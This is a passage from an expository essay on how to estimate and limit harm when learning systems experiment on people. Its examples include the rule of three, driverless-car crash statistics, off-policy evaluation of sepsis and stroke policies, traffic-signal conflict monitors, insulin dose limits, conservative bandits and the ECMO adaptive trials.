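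Monach and Branch-Elliman (2021) object that ethics boards classify risk only as minimal or more than minimal, and often confuse the risk of a treatment with the risk of joining a study of it. Both criticisms apply to the Yale study. The hospitals could have switched the alert on for every patient without any review, so most of the risk came from the alert rather than the study. The minimal-risk label also didn't include a number that later results could contradict. A useful estimate includes how many people could be hurt, and how badly, compared with what would happen to them otherwise.

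Yale's ethics board still regards most alert studies as minimal risk, according to Coons, but it now wants safeguards. Wilson's newer trials start at teaching hospitals and must pass a safety analysis before they expand to non-teaching hospitals.

### The rule of three

The rule of three puts a number on how little a clean record proves when the harm is rare. If each exposure carries a probability p of harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent exposures is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n exposures without harm, the 95% upper limit on the risk is therefore

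p ≈ 3 / n.

If 300 patients have used a dosing system without a serious overdose, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the operator needs 30,000 patients without a serious overdose.

The rule works only for harms that people can recognise when they occur and that hardly ever happen otherwise. It doesn't work for deaths among very sick inpatients, because many would have died anyway and the harm appears only as an excess over the usual death rate. With about 385 patients in each group and a death rate of 8.6%, the 95% margin on the difference between groups is about four percentage points either way, so the two non-teaching hospitals could have detected only a very large effect. To narrow the margin to one point, each group would need about 6,000 patients, as many as the entire trial.

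Deaths on American roads are rare, and exposure is measured in miles driven. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, estimates the 2025 death rate at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 in 2024 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic*, 2026). By the rule of three, a driverless fleet must drive about 273 million miles (3 / 0.000000011) without a death before its operator can rule out a higher rate than the 2025 one. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, using the rate at the time, 1.09. They got 275 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

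The required mileage changes as the death rate from human driving changes. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to about 303 million miles. NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates a rate of 1.12 for the first half of the year.

Each death makes the requirement larger. The multipliers below come from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.

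| Deaths so far | Upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to exclude a rate above 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 273 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 572 million |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 705 million |

Showing that a fleet is somewhat safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If its true death rate is 20% lower, the margin of error around the death count fits inside that gap only after about 43 deaths, which takes about 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes the same figure to RAND. It criticises such models for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

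### What driverless fleets have logged

Waymo, whose robotaxi fleet is by far the largest in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the mileage in the table's first row, but that row applies only if nobody has died. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* dates the first fatal crash involving any fully driverless vehicle to 19 January 2025, in San Francisco. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. The collision threw the rider into the path of another car, and the rider died in hospital.

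One death in 271.3 million miles gives an upper limit of about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the national rate. The death count cannot yet show whether Waymo's cars are more or less dangerous than human drivers, and Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to test for a difference in fatalities. The comparison is also rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's published figures cover city streets. In addition, NHTSA's rate counts people killed rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

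The evidence on less rare harms is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 55 fewer. The strength of the evidence for each city depends on mileage. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no such crash in 67 million miles, so the upper limit on its crash rate is 0.04 per million miles, against a human rate of 0.15. Atlanta also had none, but in only 8.6 million miles, so the upper limit there is 0.35 per million, above the human rate of 0.22. A fleet no better than human drivers could easily have had no such crashes over that distance.

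An outside check broadly supports the company. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall but a higher rate than humans in Austin, so the average hid a site with the opposite result, as it did at Yale. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the researchers first had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and allow for companies reporting scrapes that ordinary drivers would not.

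In February 2026, Apollo Go, a Chinese service, announced more than 118 million driverless miles. The public cannot use these miles to estimate harm, because the Chinese government does not publish crash data.

Most of these totals also combine many versions of the software. Waymo defends this as normal in road-safety research and notes that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. Combining them is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it is harder to justify for approving next month's release, which strictly has driven no miles. Waymo added about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so one unchanged version would need about 16 months without a death to reach 273 million. If a system learns and updates every night, no version stays in use long enough to build up such a record. Miles driven by earlier versions are evidence about a new one only to the extent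 that someone can show it behaves like them in the ways that matter for safety.

### Judging a new rule from old records

The mileage calculation measures safety by exposing people, which is no help to a reviewer who has to decide whether anyone should be exposed. Off-policy evaluation avoids this by using records made under an old decision rule to estimate how a new one would have performed. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to cases in which the old rule happened to do what the new rule would do. For N past patients the estimate is

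V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_N·G_N) / N.

G is a patient's overall result, for example 1 for survival and 0 for death. The weight w is the product, over all the decisions in that patient's care, of

(chance that the new rule would take the recorded action) / (chance that the old rule took it).

Suppose each patient's care involved ten yes/no decisions, and the old system made each one by coin toss. The new rule involves no chance, so it gives one answer at each step with probability 1. The ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2 where the recorded decision matches that answer and 0 where it doesn't. A patient's weight is the product of the ten ratios, so one mismatch makes it zero. Only about one patient in 1,024 matches at all ten steps, and that patient's weight is 2^10 = 1,024.

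If a hospital had 10,000 records, only about ten would help estimate the death rate under the new rule. Even if all ten patients survived, that rate could still be as high as 26%. The size of the database is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Reviewers should ask for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would provide the same information (ten in this example).

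The method works much better for single decisions. If a clinic has sent five reminder messages at random in equal numbers, a new rule that always chooses one of them can be evaluated on the one patient in five who received that message, or 2,000 of 10,000 records. A learner that explores at random and logs the probability of each choice produces such records. Doctors don't record the probability of choosing a given dose, so an analyst has to estimate it. If doctors acted on something missing from the database, such as how a patient looked, the estimated effect of the treatment will include differences between patients that existed before it.

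Importance sampling also cannot evaluate an action that nobody has taken. Before the Yale trial, a hospital without kidney alerts had no records of how its clinicians responded to them, so reweighting its data could not have predicted their reactions. Reviewers should expect the same problem whenever a learner may try a dose that clinicians do not already use.

Analysts can reduce the noise in several ways. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which makes the estimate more stable. But if one patient has nearly all the weight, the estimate will be close to that patient's outcome. Doubly robust methods combine the weights with a model that predicts outcomes, so a good model can make up for poor weights, or vice versa. Fitted Q-evaluation uses only a model, which predicts the long-run result of following the new rule from each patient's condition. It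 can give an answer even where few records match, but that answer is an extrapolation.

### From the AI Clinician to 2026

The best-known medical use of these methods is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It used reinforcement learning on intensive-care records to recommend treatment for sepsis. The system grouped patients with similar measurements, divided the doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) into a grid, and estimated which combination gave each group the best long-term result. Using weighted importance sampling, the researchers then estimated that more patients would survive under its recommendations than under the doctors' decisions.

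Researchers soon challenged this conclusion. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) cites a critique whose title questions whether the system learns optimal treatment. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, describe a basic difficulty with systems of this type. A learner that chooses the treatment with the highest estimated value tends to favour treatments the records cannot verify. For example, a dose that doctors gave to six patients, all of whom happened to recover, looks better than one with a solid record in six thousand. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, adds that Komorowski and colleagues did not report a check by fitted Q-evaluation.

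The field's tools have improved, but much the same problem remains. The review *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes live reinforcement learning on patients as rarely feasible because of the risk, and finds that researchers evaluate their systems inconsistently. In Pei and colleagues' sepsis system, from November 2026, a language model suggests doses that a clinician might plausibly give, and a separate program picks the one with the best estimated outcome. On past patients it scored better than the doctors by both a doubly robust estimate and fitted Q-evaluation. But when Pei and colleagues weighted whole hospital stays, 500 patients gave an effective sample size of 1.9. The reported gain must therefore depend heavily on models of what would have happened, since hardly any patients had received the recommended course of treatment. Keeping the recommendations close to clinicians' habits makes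 a bizarre dose less likely, but the outcomes of the full recommended course remain mostly unobserved.

Rhee's study shows that estimates from a large database can still be misleading. It covered drugs to prevent clots in 44,894 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. Each patient had only two decisions, with six options for each, yet the effective sample size for importance sampling was 93.6. Fitted Q-evaluation gave the learned policy a small advantage over the physicians, which appeared highly significant in one version of the analysis (P = 0.0002).

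Rhee then examined the learner's reward, which was based on the patient's disability after three months. That depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Sicker patients tend to get different treatment and to do worse, so the analysis could mistake the severity of the stroke for an effect of the drug. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from facts known before treatment and rewarded the learner only for outcomes better than predicted. The advantage fell by three-quarters and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Rhee estimated that this correction also removes up to 27% of any real benefit, which is too little to explain the drop.

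The same study compared fitted Q-evaluation with the learner's own forecast of how well its policy would do. Over about 450 training runs, the learner's forecasts were 5 to 131 times higher than the fitted Q-evaluation estimates. A reviewer can therefore refuse any estimate that comes from the model that chose the policy. Rhee's six-item checklist includes this check, along with whether enough patients received the recommended actions and whether the result holds in subgroups. The checklist comes from a single national registry, and Rhee says that others still have to validate it.

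The timing of the records also matters. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites two papers from the same year on errors from misaligning clinical data in time or regrouping it into regular intervals. If a four-hour interval combines a dose with a blood pressure reading taken after it, researchers can mistake an effect of the drug for the reason it was given.

### Simulation

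Simulation can test actions that no record contains. Developers of medical learning systems increasingly build simulators from patient records. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), for example, a language model practises on a learned model of how patients respond. Such a simulator can expose a crude fault, such as a policy that keeps raising a dose after the patient has recovered, but it can't supply evidence missing from the records. If doctors never gave a treatment, the simulated response is a guess, and if sicker patients got more of a drug, the simulator may have wrongly learned that the drug makes people sick.

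On roads, the physics is better understood, but people's behavior is hard to predict. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that humans cause, but it leaves out failures that only automated cars have.

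One such failure happened near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use and it stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver who tried to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, apparently because the service had shut down. To simulate these events, a developer would have had to think of them first and predict how surrounding drivers would react to a stationary car.

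### Shadow running

In shadow running, the system receives live data instead of simulated data but cannot carry out its decisions, and staff or drivers do not see them. The comparison group at Yale was a form of this. The software generated "silent" alerts for those patients, so the researchers could see which clinicians would have received an alert and how often. A hospital that did this before a trial would learn how many interruptions to expect, how often the alert is wrong and whether it fails at some sites.

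But the silent alerts at Yale could not have harmed anyone. If the visible ones did, the harm began when a clinician read the message, so even a perfect shadow run at the two non-teaching hospitals would have missed it. Shadow runs of driverless cars have the same gap. Understanding AI examined 78 crashes involving a driverless Waymo between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag opened. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in a couple of those cases the Waymo may have braked for something that wasn't there. A shadow run would only log this kind of needless braking, because the car does not actually slow down and no driver behind it has to stop in time.

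For a system that makes a series of decisions, shadow running also loses accuracy after the first disagreement. Suppose a dosing learner would have given less insulin at noon than the nurse did. Its four o'clock recommendation is then based on a blood sugar level produced by the nurse's dose, so the shadow run doesn't show what would have happened if the patient had received the learner's doses.

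A learner in shadow also never sees the results of the actions it would have tried. It can learn from what the staff did but not from its own exploration, so after a month in shadow it may follow a different rule from the one it would reach after a month in service. The operator can still measure how often the learner would have explored, on which patients, and how far from accepted practice, which shows who would bear the risk.

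### What a reviewer should be able to check

None of these methods gives a complete estimate, but an operator can combine them in a short document that someone else can verify. The table lists what the document should contain.

| The operator states | The reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| The most dangerous action the settings allow, and how often the system may take it | The settings themselves, rather than a description of typical behaviour |
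| Who could be hurt, including staff and bystanders | Which injuries the figures leave out |
| The present rate of harm at each site | The site's own records from before the experiment |
| The highest plausible number of extra people harmed | The rule of three or the margin of error, using only exposures to comparable versions |
| The effective sample behind any off-policy estimate | Whether another model gives the same answer, and whether it survives removing initial severity |
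| What simulation and shadow running could not show | How staff, patients or other drivers might react |
| The smallest harm the experiment could detect, overall and at each site | Whether anyone would notice before the experiment ended |

The row about who could be hurt matters because safety comparisons can leave people out. Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, so it would omit the two people who complained of back pain after their truck fell from the freeway. The rule is sound for that comparison because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that nobody hit. A road authority that wants to know the total harm still has to count those crashes separately.

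Suppose a hospital wants to estimate how many people could be harmed if a learner adjusts the doses of a sedative for 3,000 patients. Another hospital has used the same range of doses on 600 similar patients, and none had an overdose that needed emergency treatment. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of such overdoses is 0.5%, so the operator should write that the experiment could cause up to 15 of them, with none as the best guess. The ethics board can then ask whether the hospital could treat 15 overdoses in time. If it could not, the hospital can start with 200 patients, for whom the upper limit is one overdose.

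## Limiting what the system may try

An estimate such as "up to 15 overdoses" holds only while the learner stays within the dose range on which the estimate was based. The strongest safeguard is a limit in separate equipment or software that the learner cannot alter. Limits written into the learner's own rule for choosing are more flexible, but many depend on its data and estimates being right. Assigning more people to the treatment that is doing better is the weakest protection, because it starts to work only after some people have had bad results.

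### Conflict monitors and minimum times at traffic signals

A signal controller, the computer that times the lights at a junction, must never give a green light to two streams of traffic whose paths cross. Road authorities back up the controller with a second safeguard. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), an introduction from the Kansas City area's regional council, describes a conflict monitor, a separate piece of hardware that overrides the controller when it detects an unsafe condition.

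The monitor checks the voltages on the circuits that feed the lamps, so it reacts the same way whether two greens came on because of a damaged wire, a programming error or a learner's choice. Staff at Washington State's transport department (WSDOT, 2024) remove the monitor from the roadside cabinet and feed it simulated conflicts and voltage failures. They can test the limit without knowing the timing software, which is especially useful when that software changes every night.

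When the monitor finds a conflict, it switches the whole junction to flashing lights. Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), part of California's official manual, allows the switch at any moment and requires green lights to go dark, except for arrows that are permanently lit. The flashing must continue even if the controller, the monitor or both are turned off. In Texas, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* recommends flashing red in every direction after a malfunction. According to Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base*, the junction keeps flashing until a technician has fixed the fault.

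Flashing red is a fallback, a fixed and already accepted procedure that takes over when the normal system fails. It has its own risks, because drivers have to take turns and the pedestrian signals go dark. A learner that often triggers flashing red makes the junction worse even if conflicting greens never stay on together, so the road authority should count how often it is triggered.

The monitor also does not protect against some dangers. Jefferson County mentions that accidents and strong winds sometimes twist a signal head so that the wrong drivers see it, but the voltages still look normal. Some temporary signals have no monitor. For these, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) lets highway agencies prevent conflicts in other ways, and some agencies have accepted a flagger on site who can step in.

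The signal controller itself enforces limits on timing. FHWA's *Traffic Control Systems Handbook* explains that coordinating software cannot end a green before its minimum time or cut short the flashing "don't walk" period, when people finish crossing, though a train or an emergency vehicle can cut short that flashing period. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second edition, gives typical minimum greens of 10 to 15 seconds on fast main roads and as little as 2 seconds on local streets. A green shorter than drivers expect may lead to more rear-end crashes.

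An engineer still has to choose the values. Caltrans' *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026) advises allowing for a walking speed of 3.5 feet per second, or considering 2.8 where older or disabled people often cross. Crossing a 60-foot road takes about 17 seconds at the faster speed and 21 at the slower. California requires the signal to provide the crossing time the engineer calculates, but the recommended walking speed is only guidance. The manual also advises a walk signal of at least 7 seconds and permits 4 where few people cross.

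These minimums matter more once a learner controls the timing. If the learner is rewarded for reducing drivers' delay, it will tend to use a 4-second minimum whenever cars are waiting, even if the engineer who set it expected that only at quiet hours. The minimum should therefore be a time the road authority would accept in every cycle of the day.

A minimum in the controller also protects people only if the learner cannot change it. The FHWA handbook warns that in some systems the controller checks new timings from a central computer against local limits, while in others the new timings overwrite the existing settings unchecked. A reviewer should ask which kind the city has, and whether the learner sends requests to the controller or edits its settings.

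### Dose limits in automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump. It needs a firm limit on insulin because too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. This limit is harder to write than a ban on simultaneous green lights for crossing traffic, which always applies, because five units of insulin may be right after a meal but dangerous at bedtime.

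FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), the US rule for the software that calculates these doses, requires manufacturers to identify the hazards, show that they have tested a control for each one in the finished device, and keep treatment safe when the sensor and pump lose contact. The device must also store a record of its commands so that someone can reconstruct what happened. The rule does not specify a maximum dose.

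FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the Omnipod 5 shows how one product meets the requirement about lost contact. Its software recalculates the insulin dose every five minutes. If it receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it gives no more than the background dose programmed for that user. It returns to full automation when a valid reading arrives. The fallback dose cannot be zero because people with type 1 diabetes become dangerously ill without insulin.

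In the main study, 240 people used the system for about three months. Three had severe low blood sugar, and the FDA's summary attributes none of these episodes to the automated dosing. By the rule of three, the risk that the dosing causes such an episode could still be as high as about 1.3% per user over three months.

Some people with diabetes run open-source software instead, which makes the limits public. AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features* lists the highest temporary background rates the app allows, in units per hour: 2 for a child, 5 for a teenager, 10 for an adult, 12 for an insulin-resistant adult and 25 during pregnancy. These limits are crude, because a child who normally needs 0.2 units an hour could get ten times that amount and still be within the limit. The guide therefore recommends a personal maximum of four times the user's highest normal rate, which for this child would be 0.8.

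Insulin keeps working for hours, so doses that are safe one at a time can add up to too much even when the hourly rate is capped. AndroidAPS has a second setting that caps the total amount of insulin still active in the body. A sedative or a blood thinner likewise needs a limit on each dose and a limit on the accumulated amount.

OpenAPS, the project behind the app's dosing method, uses the same simple calculations as an ordinary pump instead of complicated machine learning, so patients and clinicians can follow how it chooses a dose. A learner that explored different doses would be harder to follow, so the outer limits on its doses would matter more. Those limits would also be less independent than a conflict monitor. Omnipod's dosing software runs on the pump and its app, so a reviewer has to confirm that an update to the learner cannot also change the limits.

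### Permitted actions and assignment probabilities

Outer limits have to be simple, so they still permit many bad choices. Operators can narrow the choice further by listing the permitted actions for each kind of patient. Before each decision, the software removes every action that is not on the list for the patient's present condition, and the learner picks from the rest. In a sepsis system that chooses from a grid of fluid and drug doses, clinicians might rule out large volumes of fluid for anyone with heart failure.

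The list of permitted treatments protects a patient only if the patient's record is correct. If nobody has recorded a patient's heart failure, the software will offer a dose that should be ruled out for such patients. The list can also become outdated, because clinicians write it for particular patients and the software may later be used for others. The list should specify what happens when a value is missing from the record, and the cautious choice is to allow only standard care.

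An operator can also limit how likely the system is to choose each action. Oralytics, a trial of toothbrushing prompts, kept the chance of sending a prompt between 20% and 80%. An upper bound on an uncertain treatment limits how many people get it while there is little evidence about it, but a lower bound keeps some people on an option that looks worse. With a 10% minimum, about 100 of every 1,000 patients would keep getting that option throughout the experiment.

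Lower bounds on an action's probability mainly keep the data usable for later analysis by importance sampling. In that analysis, a patient who received an action that had a 10% probability counts as ten patients, and one who received an action that had a 1% probability counts as a hundred. Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021) prove in *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* that the guarantees for such weighted estimates weaken as exploration shrinks.

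An ethics board should therefore ask what each bound is for. A 10% minimum may be justified for two accepted drugs if it helps show which is better. A treatment that looks dangerous should have no minimum, so that the learner can stop using it altogether.

### Conservative bandits

A conservative bandit limits the harm in total. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, invented a company that wants to test new web pages but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its present revenue at any time. Their constraint compares the learner's total so far with what the old page would have earned. For patients it reads

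r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t ≥ (1 − α) × t × r₀, for every t.

Here r₀ is the success rate of standard care, r₁ to r_t are the expected success rates of the treatments that the first t patients got, and α is the share of successes the operator is willing to lose. The inequality must hold after every patient, so the learner cannot take a large early loss even if later gains would make up for it.

Suppose standard care succeeds in 90% of patients and α is 0.05. Over 1,000 patients, standard care would produce 900 successes, and the learner must produce at least 0.95 × 900 = 855. If success means survival, the operator has agreed to as many as 45 additional deaths. Anyone asked to approve α = 0.05 should see that number first.

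Each patient on standard care adds 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 successes to an allowance that the learner uses for exploration. Before trying a new treatment, the learner calculates the lowest success rate consistent with the data and checks whether the total would stay at or above the minimum. If not, the patient gets standard care. At the start there are no data on the new treatment, so the learner has to count it as a certain failure, which uses 0.855 of the allowance. It therefore needs 19 patients on standard care before the 20th can get anything else. As results come in, the lowest plausible rate rises and each trial uses less of the allowance.

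Wu and colleagues compare this with a cruder plan of using the old option until the allowance covers any possible later loss, then exploring freely. Their method loses much less while learning because it starts exploring earlier and pauses when the allowance runs low. The guarantee holds only with a high probability that the operator sets in advance. If 40 hospitals each ran a learner with a 5% chance of a breach, two of them might breach the limit.

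A guarantee on totals does not protect any particular patient. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients have a rare kidney disorder, and the learner gives them a treatment that fails every time. If the other 950 get standard care, 855 of them recover, which is exactly the minimum. The learner has therefore stayed within its limit, even though 45 of the 50 would have recovered under standard care. If it also finds a better treatment for the majority, their gains leave even more room for losses among the 50. A well-designed learner would probably drop the failing treatment long before the 50th failure, but the constraint does not require it to.

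The allowance also grows with time, reaching 450 successes after 10,000 patients. A learner that has experimented little for a year may therefore have enough allowance to try something drastic in a week. An operator can reduce both problems by setting a separate minimum for each group and resetting the allowance every month. Small groups would then build up their allowance slowly, so the learner would experiment little on them. This protects them now but leaves less evidence about what works for them.

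*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires every choice to have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times that of standard care. In the example, each patient would need an expected success rate of at least 85.5%, and good results from earlier patients could not make up for a lower rate. But the learner must infer from similar doses whether an untried dose meets this standard, and the method assumes a linear relation between the features of an action and its result. The expected rate also does not account for dangers that the recorded features leave out, such as an allergy missing from the notes.

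All these guarantees depend on an accurate figure for how well standard care performs. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) first assumes that the operator knows this figure, then extends the method to cases where the learner has to estimate it. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which applies the idea to sequences of decisions, defends the assumption by arguing that a company has historical data on its current policy. In a hospital, those data can be misleading because patients differ by season. If the 90% comes from summer patients and winter patients are sicker, the learner may appear to breach the limit in winter even when standard care would have done no better. In a mild season, it could harm patients and still appear to stay within the limit.

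### Field trials and simulation

Much of this work has never been tried in live patient care or on real roads. Wu and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data, which can confirm the arithmetic but not whether a hospital's outcomes fit the model. Pei and colleagues evaluated their sepsis system only on past patients.

Existing field trials relied heavily on outer limits or human supervision. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes a 100-car test on Interstate 24 in Tennessee that used controllers trained in simulation to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. On the Nissans in the fleet, the controller changed only the speed and gap settings of the factory cruise control, which still did the braking. The test is good evidence that a learned controller can work inside an older safety system, but not that a car can safely explore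 in traffic.

The medical evidence is thinner. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a system trained on past records with 16 hospital patients. The patients' average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and none had a severe episode of low blood glucose. But there was no comparison group, and with only 16 patients, the true risk of a severe episode could still have been as high as 17%. Someone proposing live exploration of insulin doses could cite this trial as evidence of feasibility, but hardly of safety.

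### The ECMO trials

Bandit algorithms also limit harm by sending fewer people to options that are doing badly. Doctors tried an early version of this in a much-disputed trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which drains blood, adds oxygen to it in a machine and returns it so that failing lungs can rest. In the early 1980s Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan was using ECMO on newborns who seemed likely to die on a ventilator. The treatment was invasive and could cause bleeding in the brain.

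The team had seen many babies survive on ECMO and did not want to withhold it from half the babies in a trial. They chose randomised play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. For each baby, someone draws a ball, gives the matching treatment and puts the ball back. They then add a ball for the same treatment if the baby survives, or for the other treatment if the baby dies.

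The first baby got ECMO and survived, so there were then two ECMO balls and one for conventional care. The second got conventional care and died, which made the odds three to one in favour of ECMO. The next ten babies all got ECMO and survived. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett and colleagues (1985) reported that all eleven babies on ECMO survived and the one on conventional care died.

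The trial persuaded few sceptical doctors because the method had worked as its designers intended. If one of the twelve babies was going to die whatever the treatment, there was a one in twelve chance that it would be the only baby given conventional care. A single death is also compatible with almost any survival rate on conventional care, up to about 95%. The case for ECMO therefore depended on the team's belief, based on earlier patients, that at least 80% of such babies would have died without it, which is the kind of assumption a randomised trial is supposed to make unnecessary.

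The lopsided split was not unusual for this design. If every baby on ECMO survives, an urn with three balls for ECMO and one for conventional care will assign all of the next ten babies to ECMO about 23% of the time. Starting with more balls, or setting a minimum number of babies for each group, would have slowed the shift towards ECMO and produced a better comparison, but more babies would have had conventional care.

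Doctors in Boston ran another trial, which O'Rourke, Crone and colleagues published in 1989. They assigned babies evenly until four had died in one group, then gave every later baby the other treatment. By that point all nine babies on ECMO had survived, and four of the ten on conventional care had died. The next 20 babies got ECMO, and one died. The 60% survival rate on conventional care was far higher than the 20% assumed in Michigan, which gave some support to the doubts about relying on earlier patients. The Boston result was not conclusive either, because if the treatments were equally good, all four deaths would still fall in the conventional group about 5% of the time.

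Royall (1991) criticized that trial in *Ethics and Statistics in Randomized Clinical Trials*, arguing that doctors who already believed ECMO was better should not have assigned any baby to the alternative. Other critics thought the trial was too small to settle anything.

British doctors were still unsure, so they ran a larger trial that split babies evenly between the two treatments. The UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group (1996) reported that 30 of the 93 babies assigned to ECMO had died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care. The organisers stopped recruiting early because the difference was clear. If the conventional group had died at the ECMO group's rate, about 24 more of them would have lived.

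It would be unfair to blame these deaths on the 1985 design, since British doctors might have wanted their own evidence anyway and their patients differed from Michigan's. But the sequence shows how a trial can protect its own participants and leave the harm to patients in later trials. Only one baby in Michigan got the less effective treatment, while another 102 got it in the later trials and 58 of them died.

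### Is adaptive assignment kinder?

Defenders of adaptive assignment say that if the data already favour one treatment, it seems wrong to keep giving patients an equal chance of each just to get a clearer result. Alex London, a philosopher, argued in 2018 that shifting the odds as evidence builds up can be compatible with respect for patients, as long as experts still reasonably disagree about which treatment is better. The case is strongest for rare diseases, where most of the people who will ever benefit from the knowledge may be in the trial.

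Critics reply that the benefit to patients often disappears when all of them are counted. Korn and Freidlin (2011), in *Outcome-Adaptive Randomization: Is It Useful?*, compared designs for trials with a standard treatment, one new treatment and a quick result, and found that adaptive randomization had no benefit over dividing patients evenly. Hey and Kimmelman (2015), in *Are Outcome-Adaptive Allocation Trials Ethical?*, reached a similar conclusion about trials with two treatments.

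The two sides can disagree even when they look at the same figures, as an example shows. Suppose 40% of patients die on treatment A and 20% on treatment B. An adaptive method that ends up with twice as many patients on B as on A needs 240 patients to measure the difference as precisely as an even split of 200. The table follows the same 240 patients under each plan.

| Plan for 240 patients | Patients on A | Deaths |
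|---|---|---|
| Adaptive trial of all 240 | 80 | 64 |
| Even split of 200, then B for the last 40 | 100 | 68 |
| Even split of 200, then A for the last 40 | 140 | 76 |

In the adaptive trial, 64 of 240 patients die, compared with 60 of 200 in the trial with an even split. The other 40 patients still have to be treated somewhere, and across all 240 the adaptive plan saves at least four lives. However, the adaptive trial takes longer to give other hospitals an answer. If many patients elsewhere are waiting for the result, the even split is the better choice because they get the better treatment sooner.

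The example slightly overstates how well the adaptive method works. A real adaptive trial has to discover which treatment is better, and if it is small, it can lean towards the wrong one after a few unlucky results. Improvements in general care during the trial can also distort the comparison. Later patients then do better whichever treatment they get, and because most of them get the favoured treatment, it looks better than it is. An even split avoids this problem. In an adaptive trial, analysts can correct for it by comparing only patients from the same period, but they need enough people on both treatments in each period.

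There is also unfairness over time, because early participants have even odds of getting the better treatment and late ones have good odds. A well-informed patient who could wait would therefore wait, but the parents of a baby who cannot breathe do not have that choice.

*Beyond ATE* (Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi, 2025) proves that no design can minimise both the participants' losses and the error in estimating who benefits from which treatment. It also supports a compromise, by showing that a fixed split between treatments and a pure effort to minimise losses are both worse than necessary. The operator can adjust a setting in the method to choose how much loss to accept in return for accuracy. The proof assumes that each patient's result is known before the next assignment, so it does not cover treatments whose effects take months to appear.

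Li and colleagues also warn that a good average can hide harm to some groups, and that too little exploration may leave minorities with a poor policy after the experiment. For example, an algorithm that drops a treatment after bad results in mostly young patients may never collect the data to show that it suits older ones.

A hospital that uses adaptive assignment to choose between two accepted treatments for its own patients should cap the share of patients who get the less familiar treatment and assign patients evenly for a minimum period at the start. A trial meant to change practice elsewhere can keep the even split throughout and limit harm with a firm rule for stopping early. In either case, before enrolling the first patient, the operator should write down how strong the evidence must be to convince a doctor who expects the opposite result.

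## Consent, notice and the right to refuse

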